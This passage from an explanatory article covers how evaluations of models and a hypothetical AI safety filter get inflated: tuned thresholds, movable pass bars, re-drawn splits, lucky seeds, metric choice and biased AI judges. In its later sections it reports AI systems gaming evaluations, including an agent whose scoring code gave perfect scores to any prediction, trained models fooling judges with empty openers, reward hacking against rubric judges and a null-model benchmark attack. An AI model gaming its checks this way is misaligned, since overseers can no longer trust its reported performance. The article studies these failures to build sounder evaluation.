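Their results agree with earlier simulations, including those by Ewald (2006) and by Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008) in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*. Arredondo Montero (2025), in *A tailored fit that doesn't fit all*, reviewed the literature on methods and found that researchers still often choose and evaluate a threshold on the same data. Reviewers who check such studies with QUADAS-2, a standard checklist for bias, often rate the risk as low because they see a stated threshold and assume the researchers chose it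 in advance.

### Corrections for a tuned cut-off

A team that has already searched for a cut-off can correct for the search. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of cut-offs tried. With 27 cut-offs, the P-value must be below 0.05/27, or about 0.002, instead of 0.05. This is stricter than necessary because it doesn't account for the similarity between neighbouring cut-offs.

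A sharper correction takes that similarity into account. If the search leaves out a share ε of the cases at each end of the scale, the corrected P-value is approximately

φ(z)·(z − 1/z)·ln((1 − ε)²/ε²) + 4φ(z)/z,

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds in size with a probability equal to the lowest P-value found. In the real Freiburg data, before any shuffling, Holländer and colleagues found a best cut-off with P = 0.007. With ε = 0.1, z is 2.70 and the formula gives 0.123. When they applied it to the hundred shuffled data sets, the number of significant results fell from 44 to 5, as it should.

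A corrected P-value still leaves the size of the effect too large. According to the uncorrected analysis, patients above the cut-off had 2.37 times the risk of those below it, with a 95% interval from 1.27 to 4.43. Holländer and colleagues corrected this in two steps. They first multiplied the logarithm of the relative risk, β, by a shrinkage factor

c = 1 − var(β)/β²,

which is close to 1 for a strong effect and smaller for a weak or noisy one. That lowered the relative risk to 2.10. They then drew new samples from the patients, with replacement, and repeated the whole search in each sample, a procedure known as the bootstrap. The resulting interval ran from 0.74 to 5.97, so the data were compatible with no effect at all.

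In the shuffled data, 39 of the 100 ordinary intervals wrongly excluded a zero effect. An ordinary interval is calculated as if the cut-off had been known in advance, so it leaves out the uncertainty about where the cut-off belongs. Shrinkage alone reduced the number of wrong intervals only to 17, while repeating the search in bootstrap samples reduced it to 5.

Tuning the threshold does the most harm when the marker has little or no effect. In simulations with 100 patients, the ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect only 59.5% of the time when the marker was useless, but 97.5% of the time when it raised the risk 1.8-fold.

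Cross-validation can replace the formula. In the two-fold version that Williams and colleagues describe, researchers split the cases randomly in half, find the best cut-off in each half, use it to classify the other half, and run one test on the combined classifications. *A simulation study of cross-validation for selecting an optimal cutpoint in univariate survival analysis* (Faraggi and Simon, 1996) found that the ordinary search overstated the relative risk by about 10%, while cross-validation understated it by at most 5%.

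A machine-learning team doesn't need a correction if it chooses the cut-off on its validation set, but medical studies often have too few patients to set some aside for validation.

Levis and colleagues also recommend reporting the accuracy at every possible cut-off, not only the best one. Readers can then look up a cut-off chosen for other reasons and find an accuracy that isn't biased by the authors' search. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, written for dental research, require authors to say whether they set their cut-offs before the study or after collecting the data. A team building a filter could do the same by publishing the full table of output scores and labels, along with the cut-off and the date the team chose it.

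### When the pass bar moves

Researchers in the tumour studies kept the significance threshold at P < 0.05, but because they searched for the cut-off, about 40% of useless markers passed. As many would have passed with a fixed cut-off and a threshold of P < 0.40. Moving the threshold openly has the same effect on what passes, but it leaves the measurement unchanged.

Suppose the company runs 500 independent trials in which testers try to get a dangerous request past the filter. It announces that the filter must fail in no more than 5% of them, or 25 trials. Unknown to the company, the true failure rate is 7%. Such a filter fails 35 times on average, with a standard deviation of 5.7. It has about a 4% chance of failing 25 times or fewer, so the test will nearly always reject it.

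Now suppose the company would raise the failure threshold to 6% after seeing the count. The filter then passes with up to 30 failures, which happens about 22% of the time. If the company would go as high as 7%, the chance is about 54%. Even if the company rarely moves the threshold, the chance of passing depends on the loosest one it would accept, whatever it announced.

We can measure how much a pass should convince an outsider by comparing how often a good filter and a bad one would pass. In the table, a good filter has a true failure rate of 4%.

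| Loosest bar the company would accept | Chance that the 7% filter passes | Chance that the 4% filter passes | Ratio of the two chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 89% | 21 |
| 6% | 22% | 99% | 4.5 |
| 7% | 54% | 99.9% | 1.8 |
| Whatever the result requires | 100% | 100% | 1 |

By Bayes' rule, an outsider who hears only "passed" should multiply the odds in favour of the good filter by the number in the last column. If both filters seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability of the good one rises to 95% with a fixed 5% bar, but only to 65% if the bar could have moved to 7%. If the bar always moves far enough for the filter to pass, the probability stays at 50%.

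The last row is the simplest case of the general argument. A pass is evidence that a filter is good only if the procedure could have failed it, and would fail bad filters more often than good ones. The trials in that row had no effect on the verdict, even if they were expensive and honestly run.

An outsider usually can't tell which row applies. If the filter fails 24 times and passes at the announced 5% threshold, the company hasn't moved the threshold, but an outsider can't see what it would have done with 30 failures. Publicly fixing the threshold makes the first row credible because any later change would be visible.

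### The objection that the data are the same

Some statisticians reject this kind of argument. According to the *likelihood principle*, the evidence an experiment provides about an unknown quantity depends only on how probable the observed data are under each possible value of that quantity. On this view, what the experimenter planned, or would have done with other data, is irrelevant. Thirty failures in 500 trials would be the same evidence about the filter's failure rate whether the threshold was 5%, 6% or never set.

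Applied to the count, the objection is correct. For a true failure rate p, the probability of 30 failures in 500 trials is proportional to

p³⁰(1 − p)⁴⁷⁰,

and the bar doesn't appear in it. The measured rate of 6% is an unbiased estimate of p whatever the company does with the bar afterwards. A reader who has the count can ignore the verdict altogether.

That reader may also reach the opposite conclusion from one who has only the verdict. Under the formula, 30 failures are about 6.5 times as probable with a true rate of 7% as with 4%, so the count is evidence that the filter is bad. If the company raises the threshold to 6% and announces a pass, a reader who trusts the announcement will think the test gave evidence that the filter is good.

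For someone who hears only "passed", the verdict is the data, and its probability depends on how far the threshold could have moved. The likelihood principle therefore doesn't justify ignoring the movable threshold when interpreting the announcement. The ratios in the table are themselves likelihood ratios, so the two schools agree about the verdict, even if they disagree about whether the company's intentions should affect the interpretation of a count of 24.

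The 24 failures are enough to estimate how often this filter fails. But anyone deciding whether to trust the company's testing programme needs to know how often it lets bad filters through, which depends on what the company would have done if the count had been different. Out of a hundred filters with a 7% failure rate, the company would release about 4 under a fixed 5% threshold and about 54 under a threshold that can rise to 7%.

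Another reason not to move the bar has nothing to do with error rates. The company presumably chose 5% by judging how much harm from missed requests it could accept in exchange for the filter's benefits. Thirty failures are information about the filter and don't make a missed request any less harmful, so they give even a strict follower of the likelihood principle no reason to accept a higher rate. Other new information might justify a higher rate, such as the discovery that the original bar rested on an arithmetic mistake, provided the company records the change and the results it already knew when it made the change.

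The measured rate stays unbiased only if the company would have published it whether or not the filter passed. Suppose the company keeps the 5% bar but publishes results only for filters that pass. Among filters with a true failure rate of 7%, those that pass will have an average measured rate of about 4.7%. The published rates are too low even though the trials were sound and the bar never moved, because these filters pass only when chance makes their measured rate low.

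### Why the objection can't rescue a tuned cut-off

Moving the filter's cut-off changes the number of errors, whereas raising the bar after the 500 trials would not have changed the number of failures, which had already happened. When the filter team lowered the cut-off to 0.45, it changed which prompts counted as errors, and it picked 0.45 because the resulting total was low. The reported 901 correct decisions are therefore too high on average, even if the team also publishes a full account of the search.

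The likelihood principle concerns the evidence in all the data, so it doesn't support a single figure picked for being high. A follower of the principle could correctly point out that the full table of 1,000 output scores and labels is the same whichever cut-offs the team tried, and a good statistical analysis of the whole table could estimate the accuracy at 0.45 fairly. Besides counting the correct decisions at 0.45, that analysis would use the scores on either side and prior knowledge of how smoothly accuracy usually changes with the cut-off. It would normally lower an isolated peak towards the accuracies at nearby cut-offs. Levis and colleagues suggest smoothing of this kind for depression questionnaires.

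If the company moved the bar, it can publish the count with the old and new bars, and readers can apply whichever they prefer. But if the team tuned the cut-off on the test prompts, publishing both cut-offs doesn't correct the number. The team has to estimate the bias, as Holländer and colleagues did, or score the filter at 0.45 on prompts it didn't use to choose that cut-off.

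## What goes wrong when the split is changed after results are seen?

Even with the model and threshold fixed, a team can raise the score by changing which cases it tests on. It can redraw the test set at random until the score looks good, remove hard items, or drop "outliers". It can also change the rule for dividing the data, such as how related items are grouped or which date separates training from test data.

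### Ten draws from one pool

Suppose a finished model is right on 750 of 1,000 labelled items that played no part in its training. A developer draws 200 of them as a test set, using a *random seed*, a number that determines every choice a random-number generator makes. A different seed gives a different test set. Because the developer draws a fifth of the pool without replacement, the scores vary around 75% by slightly less than the usual standard error:

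√(0.75 × 0.25 / 200) × √(800 / 999) = 2.74 points.

By the best-of-k calculation, the best of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard errors too high, or about 4.2 points here. The developer would report about 79% for a model that gets 75%. Anyone who reruns the code with the same seed will get the same 79%, so reproducing the result won't reveal that the developer tried other seeds.

The effect is smaller with more data. If the filter team reshuffled its 10,000 prompts ten times, and the true accuracy stayed at 88% after each retraining, the highest of the ten test scores would be about 89.5%.

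Redrawing the test set can also produce a false winner. Suppose two models are equally good, and the developer tests at the 5% level whether the new one beats the old one. With ten independent test sets, the chance of at least one "significant" win is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Test sets drawn from one pool aren't independent, because they share items. Two random sets of 200 items from a pool of 1,000 share 40 items on average, which gives their results a correlation of about 0.2 and lowers the chance to about 34%. If each test set contained 800 of the 1,000 items, the chance would be about 15%.

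Test splits drawn from the same pool overlap, so false wins tend to come in groups. If the new model happens to do well on the pool as a whole, it will win on many of the draws, and each win can look like a separate confirmation. Seven wins in ten draws from one pool are therefore weaker evidence than seven wins on ten fresh test sets.

### Removing failures

Suppose the model gets 150 of 200 test items right, and the developer removes ten of the 50 failures as outliers. The score rises from 75% to 150/190, or 78.9%. This gain is almost as large as the gain from picking the best of ten draws, and it doesn't depend on chance. If the developer had removed ten items without regard to the model's answers, 7.5 of them would have been successes on average, and the expected score would have stayed at 75%.

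The harm from removing items depends on whether the removal rule uses the model's results. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured many kinds of data leakage on 2,047 data sets by comparing a sound workflow with one that had a single flaw. Fitting an automatic outlier detector to all the data, instead of only the training portion, raised the ranking metric AUC by less than 0.005. The detector was fitted partly to held-out data, but it didn't select items based on the model's mistakes.

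Some test items really are faulty, and a team can correct them fairly if it searches the successes as hard as the failures.

### Standard splits and random splits

Many fields avoid redrawing the split by having everyone use the same *standard split*, but a method can then score best because it suits that one test set. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, tested this on six programs that label each word's part of speech. On the standard split of a newspaper text collection, each program was significantly better than its predecessor, as published results had suggested.

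Gorman and Bedrick then repeated the comparison on 20 random splits. Most of the ranking held, but the Stanford tagger was significantly better than the earlier LAPOS on only one split. On a re-annotated version of the text, it was never significantly better and was worse on 14 of the 20 splits. They used the Bonferroni correction for the 20 tests, which remains valid when the tests depend on one another.

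Splitting at random by sentence can put sentences from one article in both the training and test sets, so the test set contains names and topics that also appear in training. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in a single training article and only once in the test set. A random split would probably spread that article's occurrences across both sets. Gorman and Bedrick suggest that this is why scores were slightly higher on the random splits. A developer who switches from splitting by article to splitting by sentence can therefore get a higher accuracy score without improving the model.

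Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits overstate performance on new text. They compared several splitting rules on seven language tasks and tested each model on new samples that users would expect it to handle. The figures below, for four of the tasks, show the share of a random guesser's errors that the model avoided.

| Task | Random split | Longest sentences as test set | Very dissimilar items as test set | New samples |
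|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting which word a sentence contains | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |

Each of these rules has a reasonable argument behind it, so a developer who chooses among them after seeing the results can easily justify the choice. The random split gives the highest score on the first two tasks, and the split by sentence length gives the highest on the other two. Averaging over more random splits doesn't help, because they all overstate performance for the same reason.

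The time boundary matters when the data change over time. On 14 data sets with genuine timestamps, Roth found that randomly mixing past and future cases raised the AUC by 0.023 on average. On data without drift, the effect was close to zero. Suppose a filter team trains on prompts from before May and tests on later ones, and a new style of attack appeared in June. If the team moves the boundary to July after a poor result, examples of the new attack enter the training set and the score goes up. Training on those examples may be sensible, but the test no longer shows how well the filter handles an attack it hasn't seen.

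### Lucky training seeds

Seeds usually control training as well, including the model's initial weights and the order of the training data. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained the same image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. Accuracy averaged 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. With 50 seeds on ImageNet, the best and worst runs of a pretrained model were about 0.5 points apart. Picard says the computer-vision community would treat either gap as a significant improvement.

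Finding a seed with an extreme score takes a long search. The best of ten CIFAR-10 seeds would be only about 0.35 points above average, according to the best-of-k formula. But Picard points out that developers can search without knowing it, because each minor change to a model also has a random effect on its score, as a new seed would.

Choosing a seed isn't wrong in itself. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) argues that developers should tune the seed like any other setting, which they can do on validation data. Bethard objects to other habits, such as running everything with one fixed seed, and found risky uses of seeds in more than half of 85 language-processing papers.

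*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) calls picking seeds for their test results "seed hacking" and simulates it for a method that is no better than its baseline. Under a common rule, a new method wins if its mean score minus its standard deviation is above the baseline's mean plus the baseline's standard deviation. In each of five sets of 1,000 simulations, this rule produced between 345 and 402 false wins.

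The gain from picking the best seed depends on the size of the data set and the differences between models. Roth found that picking the best seed raised the AUC by 0.045 on average, but that the gain disappeared once the data set reached about 5,000 cases. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studied small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The gap between the best architecture and a simple linear one was 0.109, about ten times the average gain from picking the best seed in that study.

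Seeds matter more when the model's training is unstable or the claimed improvement is small. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), one configuration of a self-improving detector of faked medical images scored 87.0, the study's best result. Two more runs of that configuration scored 76.5 and 74.5, for an average no better than a version that did not learn. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a self-improvement method that gained 4.0 points with one seed and lost 2.8 and 1.0 points with two others. The first run used a larger set of problems, but its gain remained when the researchers scored all three runs on the same 175 problems.

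### Reporting every split

Gorman and Bedrick did nothing wrong by drawing 20 test sets, because they reported all 20. Redrawing the split is a problem only when a team uses the results to choose which draws to report. If a team fixes the number of splits in advance and reports the average and the spread, more splits make the result more trustworthy.

In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured where the variation comes from by changing one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, on five tasks. Resampling the data caused the most variation, while the model's initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance. For classification, the variation from resampling was about what the standard-error formula predicts from the size of the test set. The relative sizes of these effects can differ for large pretrained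 models. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the training seed of a language model moved its score about twice as much as the sampling error of a 1,000-item benchmark.

Repeated splits don't create new data, though. Bouthillier and colleagues give the variance of an average of k results, each with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, as

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k)·ρσ².

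They use it for training runs that share the same tuned settings, but it also applies to overlapping test sets. For the pool of 1,000 items, σ is 3.06 points and ρ is 0.2, so averaging ten draws gives a standard error of 1.6 points, compared with 1.0 for ten fresh test sets. More draws can't reduce it below 1.4, the standard error from scoring the model on all 1,000 items. Repeated splits are mainly useful when the same data must also train the model.

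To compare two methods, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend checking how often one beats the other across paired runs. They suggest requiring it to win at least 75% of the time, along with a test that the result isn't due to chance. In their simulations, comparing single runs showed a false improvement about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. Their method cut these rates to about 5% and 30%.

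*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) is a good example of full reporting. It tests a method for correcting a visual defect detector on 20 splits and reports every result. For images of toothbrushes, the change in AUC ranged from −0.03 to +0.31. A single split could also reverse the ranking of two strategies for choosing images.

### Five splits from 500 questions

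In *Regimes*, Nakajima (2026) applied this to a self-improving AI system. The system answers questions about long chat histories, diagnoses its errors and proposes repairs, mostly new instructions in its prompt. For each of five seeds, Nakajima drew 50 questions for developing repairs and another 100 for deciding whether to keep them, all from the same pool of 500.

| Seed | Accuracy before and after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | P-value |
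|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 74% → 82% | 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| 11 | 77% → 83% | 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 23 | 71% → 76% | 7 | 2 | 0.180 |
| 5 | 78% → 88% | 11 | 1 | 0.006 |
| 101 | 78% → 79% | 7 | 6 | 1.000 |

Someone who reported only seed 5 could have claimed a gain of 10 points with strong statistical support, but the average gain across seeds is 6 points. Two results are significant on their own, but only seed 5 has a P-value below 0.01, the Bonferroni threshold for five tests. Even that P-value is too favourable, as Nakajima says, because the system accepted four repairs in a row using the same 100 questions.

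In total, 43 answers became right and 13 became wrong across the five splits (P < 0.0001). Nakajima treats this total as descriptive only, because the splits share questions. Two random sets of 100 questions from a pool of 500 share about 20, and five such sets contain only about 336 different questions.

Nakajima calls the significance tests exploratory and regards the consistent direction of the gains as the main evidence. But the system kept a repair only if it didn't lower accuracy on the 100 questions, so the selection rule itself favored a positive result. Nakajima proposes testing the final version on a third set of questions that isn't used to develop or select repairs.

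For seed 101, one intermediate version showed a gain of 9 points, but later repairs reduced the final gain to 1. Nakajima reports the final version because choosing the best intermediate one would have meant selecting on the outcome.

### When agents choose their own splits

An AI agent that builds models can change its split hundreds of times without anyone noticing. *AIRA2*, a paper from Meta by Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), compares two ways of scoring such agents. Its system runs eight agents in parallel on 30 past Kaggle competitions and builds new solutions from those that scored well. Under the first scoring method, the agents choose their own validation splits, write the scoring code and report their own scores.

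The second arrangement fixes the split before the search begins:

1. Agents train models on 80% of the labelled data.
2. A separate program scores each solution on another 10%. Agents see the score but not the labels, and the scores guide the search.
3. When the search ends, the program uses the last 10% to choose the final solution.

The researchers then scored the final solutions on the competitions' test data. The results below are average percentile ranks on the competition leaderboards, where 100 is first place. Each has a standard error of about 4 points.

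| Search time | Agents' own splits and scores | Fixed, hidden evaluation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 43.4 | 59.9 | 16.5 |
| 24 hours | 56.8 | 71.8 | 15.0 |
| 72 hours | 56.3 | 76.0 | 19.7 |

The agents made no progress after the first day when they used their own splits and scores, but kept improving through 72 hours with the fixed evaluation. The paper's text reports gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72. These figures don't match the paper's table, but the benefit is large in both.

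The comparison doesn't show how much of this benefit came from fixing the split, because the second arrangement also hid the labels, took scoring away from the agents and used separate data for the final choice. Changing splits may not have been the main problem. Schneider and colleagues found that drawing a new validation split for each configuration made the scores more misleading but the choice of model slightly better. In their runs, however, the same code scored every configuration.

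Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe a competition in which an agent wrote that code. The agent stored the correct answers as text but set up the scoring function for numbers, so the function returned a perfect score for any predictions. A search that relies on such a score will keep that solution as its best indefinitely.

### Noise or overfitting?

Earlier studies found that research agents got worse during long searches and attributed this to overfitting. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute it more to noisy evaluation, such as lucky splits and scoring bugs, than to memorised data. They argue that if agents were fitting the data that guided the search, choosing the final solution by its search score should give worse test results as the search goes on. Instead, test results kept improving. Choosing by search score also worked almost as well as choosing by the last 10% of the data, which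 the search had never used. Choosing by the test scores themselves would have gained only about 4 more points.

This is good evidence that overfitting didn't ruin the choice of solution, but the search scores could still have been too high. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned models on test data, the reported accuracy rose, although the chosen models were no worse. Noise and overfitting also overlap more than the argument implies. A lucky split does little harm until someone selects the solution it favoured, which is selection bias even if no model has memorised anything.

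*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a case that fits the noise explanation. An agent was trying to improve how well a language model follows instructions. Its modified model scored 0.52 on 50 prompts, against 0.47 for the original. The standard error was 0.07, so the difference could easily have been chance. When the agent switched to all 541 prompts, the improvement disappeared.

But a fixed evaluation with hidden data can also fail. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to choose 32 of 107 computer tasks so that a model's results on those 32 would predict its score on the full set. The agent received only the average prediction error over six models, each predicted from the other five. Over 34 attempts, that error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01. On a seventh model not used in the search, it rose from 3.90 to 4.00. With only six models to predict, the agent could find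 a selection that predicted their scores almost perfectly but didn't improve predictions for a new model. Hambardzumyan and colleagues don't rule out that true overfitting will become a problem as agents get more computing power.

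## What goes wrong when the evaluator is chosen, changed or exploited?

Even if the model, the threshold and the split stay fixed, the evaluator can make the score misleading. A team can choose the evaluator after seeing results. A search can exploit flaws in an unchanged evaluator. Anyone with access to the scoring code, including an AI agent, can alter it or read the answers stored beside it.

### Seventy-two evaluations of one filter

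Suppose the filter team tests the old and new versions on the same 1,000 prompts, 500 of them harmful, and compares only their blocking decisions. It finds the following.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts blocked | 430 | 455 |
| Harmless prompts blocked | 50 | 80 |
| Accuracy | 88.0% | 87.5% |
| Precision (share of blocked prompts that are harmful) | 89.6% | 85.0% |
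| Recall (share of harmful prompts blocked) | 86.0% | 91.0% |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 87.8% | 87.9% |

The new version has higher recall and F1 but lower accuracy and precision. The right choice depends on how bad a missed harmful prompt is compared with a false alarm, which the company could have decided before the test. If the team decides afterwards, it can defend whichever version it already prefers, because all four metrics are standard.

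The team could also use ROC AUC or the AI judge's pass rate for the filter's reasons, which makes six metrics. The filter outputs text, so the scoring code needs a rule for extracting the number. The code could take the first number or the last, and it could count badly formatted answers as errors or leave them out, which gives four possible rules. With three prompt formats, the team has 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 possible evaluations. Two candidate judges and two baselines would bring the total to 288.

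Suppose the two versions are equally good by every metric, and the team tests at the 5% level whether the new one is better. With 72 independent evaluations, the chance of at least one statistically significant win would be 97.5%. The real chance is lower because the evaluations share prompts and many of the same outputs. It would be about half if every pair of results had a correlation of 0.5, and about 18% if the correlation were 0.9.

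### Undisclosed flexibility in psychology

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, called such choices "researcher degrees of freedom". They simulated experiments with two groups of 20 people and no real difference between them, and counted how often a researcher with some freedom of choice could report a P-value below 0.05.

| What the researcher may choose | False positives | Similar choice when testing a model |
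|---|---|---|
| Either of two outcome measures, or their average | 9.5% | Which metric to report |
| Whether to add 10 people per group after a non-significant result | 7.7% | Whether to add test prompts after a poor score |
| Whether to control for gender | 11.7% | Whether to adjust for answer length |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% | Whether to drop one type of prompt |
| All of these | 60.7% | |

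Each of these freedoms involves only a few options, and none looks alarming alone. With all four combined, the false-positive rate was still 21.5% at a stricter significance level of 0.01.

Simmons and colleagues also used these freedoms in a real experiment with 20 students, who listened to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or a control song. After adjusting for the age of each student's father, they reported that listening to the Beatles song had made students nearly a year and a half younger by birth date (P = 0.040).

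### When the team runs only one evaluation

These problems can affect even a team that ran just one of the 72 evaluations, by Gelman and Loken's (2013) argument in *The garden of forking paths*. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of analysis choices. If the researchers fix φ in advance, the usual error rates hold. If they make those choices after looking at the data, the test is T(y; φ(y)), and different data would have led to a different analysis.

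Suppose the team reads the outputs and notices that the new version often writes its score in words, which the code can't read. The team decides to leave those prompts out, because a formatting problem is weak evidence about the filter's judgement. If the old version had written the unreadable scores, the team might have counted them as errors, because a filter with unreadable output is useless. Both rules are sensible, and the team would have run only one evaluation in either case, but the choice of rule would have favoured the new version both times.

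Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who reports a P-value has already accepted reasoning about other data, because a P-value is itself a statement about other data. On this view, researchers can be criticised for what they would have done with different data, though Gelman and Loken acknowledge that this may seem unfair. They also say that forking paths do little damage when real differences are large and measurements are precise. A filter that leads by 20 points will probably lead under most of the 72 evaluations, but a half-point lead may depend on the extraction rule.

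Language models make it easy to try many experimental designs and analyses. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number. Vaccaro combined nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for outliers to produce 2,430 versions of the experiment. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, meaning that the number pushed estimates away, to above 1. The typical human range is 0.3 to 0.6.

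Some of that spread must reflect real differences between models and questions, not arbitrary choices by the researcher. But a researcher could still pick three models from different companies that all show human-like anchoring, and present them as evidence that the finding is robust. As with a lucky seed, publishing the code wouldn't expose the selection.

### What AI judges reward

Even if the team fixes its evaluator in advance and never changes it, any AI judge in the evaluator probably has systematic biases that a search can exploit.

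Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured such preferences in five language models used as judges by showing them pairs of answers that deserved a tie. The largest bias concerned style. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges strongly preferred the one with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. On 30 of these pairs, they chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models also favoured padded answers, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones.

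Earlier studies found that judges favour whichever answer comes first, but Soumik found almost no such bias. Lists of judges' weaknesses go out of date quickly, and newer models have since replaced the judges Soumik tested too.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant answer to every prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4 model compared each answer with a reference model's, the null model achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%, while the best verified real model had 57.5%. Answers that merely praised themselves won less than 1% of the time, so the researchers had to construct a text that confused the judge about what it was comparing. They did this without using the benchmark's prompts, so keeping those prompts secret would not have prevented it.

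Judges can also fail when they are given the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing openers such as "Thought process:", which the judge marked as correct. The researchers then tried ten empty answers, including single punctuation marks, on a range of judges. On one set of general questions, Llama 3 70B accepted them 66.2% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10.4%, o1 0.9% and Claude 4 0.7%.

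### Repairing a judge

Some changes to how judges score bring them closer to human opinion. Soumik had judges score several criteria, reason step by step and compare each pair in both orders. Agreement with people rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a production system in which four rounds of rewriting a judge's scoring criteria brought no improvement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement with the reference labels from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five cases out of 54. The gain over the original judge was three cases, and another model had produced most of the reference labels.

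But agreement on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of a judge's reliability under optimisation. Zhao and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning and majority voting didn't reliably protect judges against empty answers, and sometimes made things worse. Training worked better. They took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to a judge's 160,000 training examples. The two judges trained this way accepted almost no empty answers on the general questions and kept their high agreement with people. On a second benchmark, the larger judge still accepted up to 5.1% of empty answers.

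In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether a more accurate judge is harder to exploit. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems with an AI judge as the only source of reward. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, and another was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the model learned to exploit the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one.

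Their explanation is that a flaw matters only if the model stumbles on it. They define a pattern's *exposure* as

N × (share of answers that show the pattern) × (share of those that the judge wrongly accepts),

where N is the number of answers per training step. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 1% of answers and fools the judge 75% of the time has an exposure of 1.92. That was the lowest exposure at which exploitation began in the main runs. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's error rate alone identified the right pattern in only six.

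Lyu and colleagues had planted the patterns in the model because it almost never produced them naturally. Three runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps, so the experiment is better evidence of which flaw a search will find first than of how often searches find one. A team can apply this by checking how its judge handles the phrases that its own filter tends to produce. *EvoRS* (2026), a paper on training with AI judges, concludes from earlier studies that developers must check a judge on answers produced during optimisation as well as on a fixed collection.

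### Why a fresh test set misses the flaw

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + noise.

A fresh test set exposes a version that scored well by luck, because the noise in its score changes with the prompts. A judge's bias toward a certain kind of answer remains, because it affects the scores on every new prompt.

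Suppose 800 of the filter's 1,000 test answers should pass because both the decision and the reason are right. At first the judge passes 95% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones, so the score is 78%. After many rounds of prompt changes, the filter has picked up phrases that make the judge more likely to pass bad answers. The filter still gives 800 good answers, but the judge now passes 70% of the bad ones, and the score rises to 90%. A test on 1,000 fresh prompts will again give about 90%. Using 100,000 prompts will greatly reduce the margin of error, but the score will still be about 10 percentage points too high.

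A second evaluator that doesn't share the weakness can reveal it. A person who checks 100 of the answers the judge passed should find about 16 bad ones, compared with about 3 at the start. The team doesn't need new prompts for this check.

It is also possible to correct the score for the judge's errors, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) does in a more elaborate way. If the judge passes a share t of good answers and a share f of bad ones, the simplest correction is

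true share = (pass rate − f) / (t − f).

With the original error rates, the correction turns the first score of 78% into the true 80%. But applying the same rates to the later score of 90% gives 94%, which is further from the true 80% than the uncorrected score. With the current f of 0.70, the correction gives 80% again. The team therefore has to measure the judge's error rates on the filter's latest answers.

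Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed this pattern in training. They trained a language model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. They then tested the model on questions it hadn't trained on, and a panel of three stronger models from different companies applied the same criteria to the same answers.

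The score from GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, kept rising on the new questions, while the panel's levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. During training, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The model's score on a separate medical benchmark also stopped rising. It peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

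A stronger training judge reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The panel still rejected 15% to 28% of newly credited criteria, and this rate showed no upward trend.

### How independent is a second judge?

A second judge can expose only the errors it doesn't share with the first. In the worked example, the first judge passes 140 bad answers. If a second judge passes 100 of those and recognises good answers equally well, it will report 86% instead of 80%.

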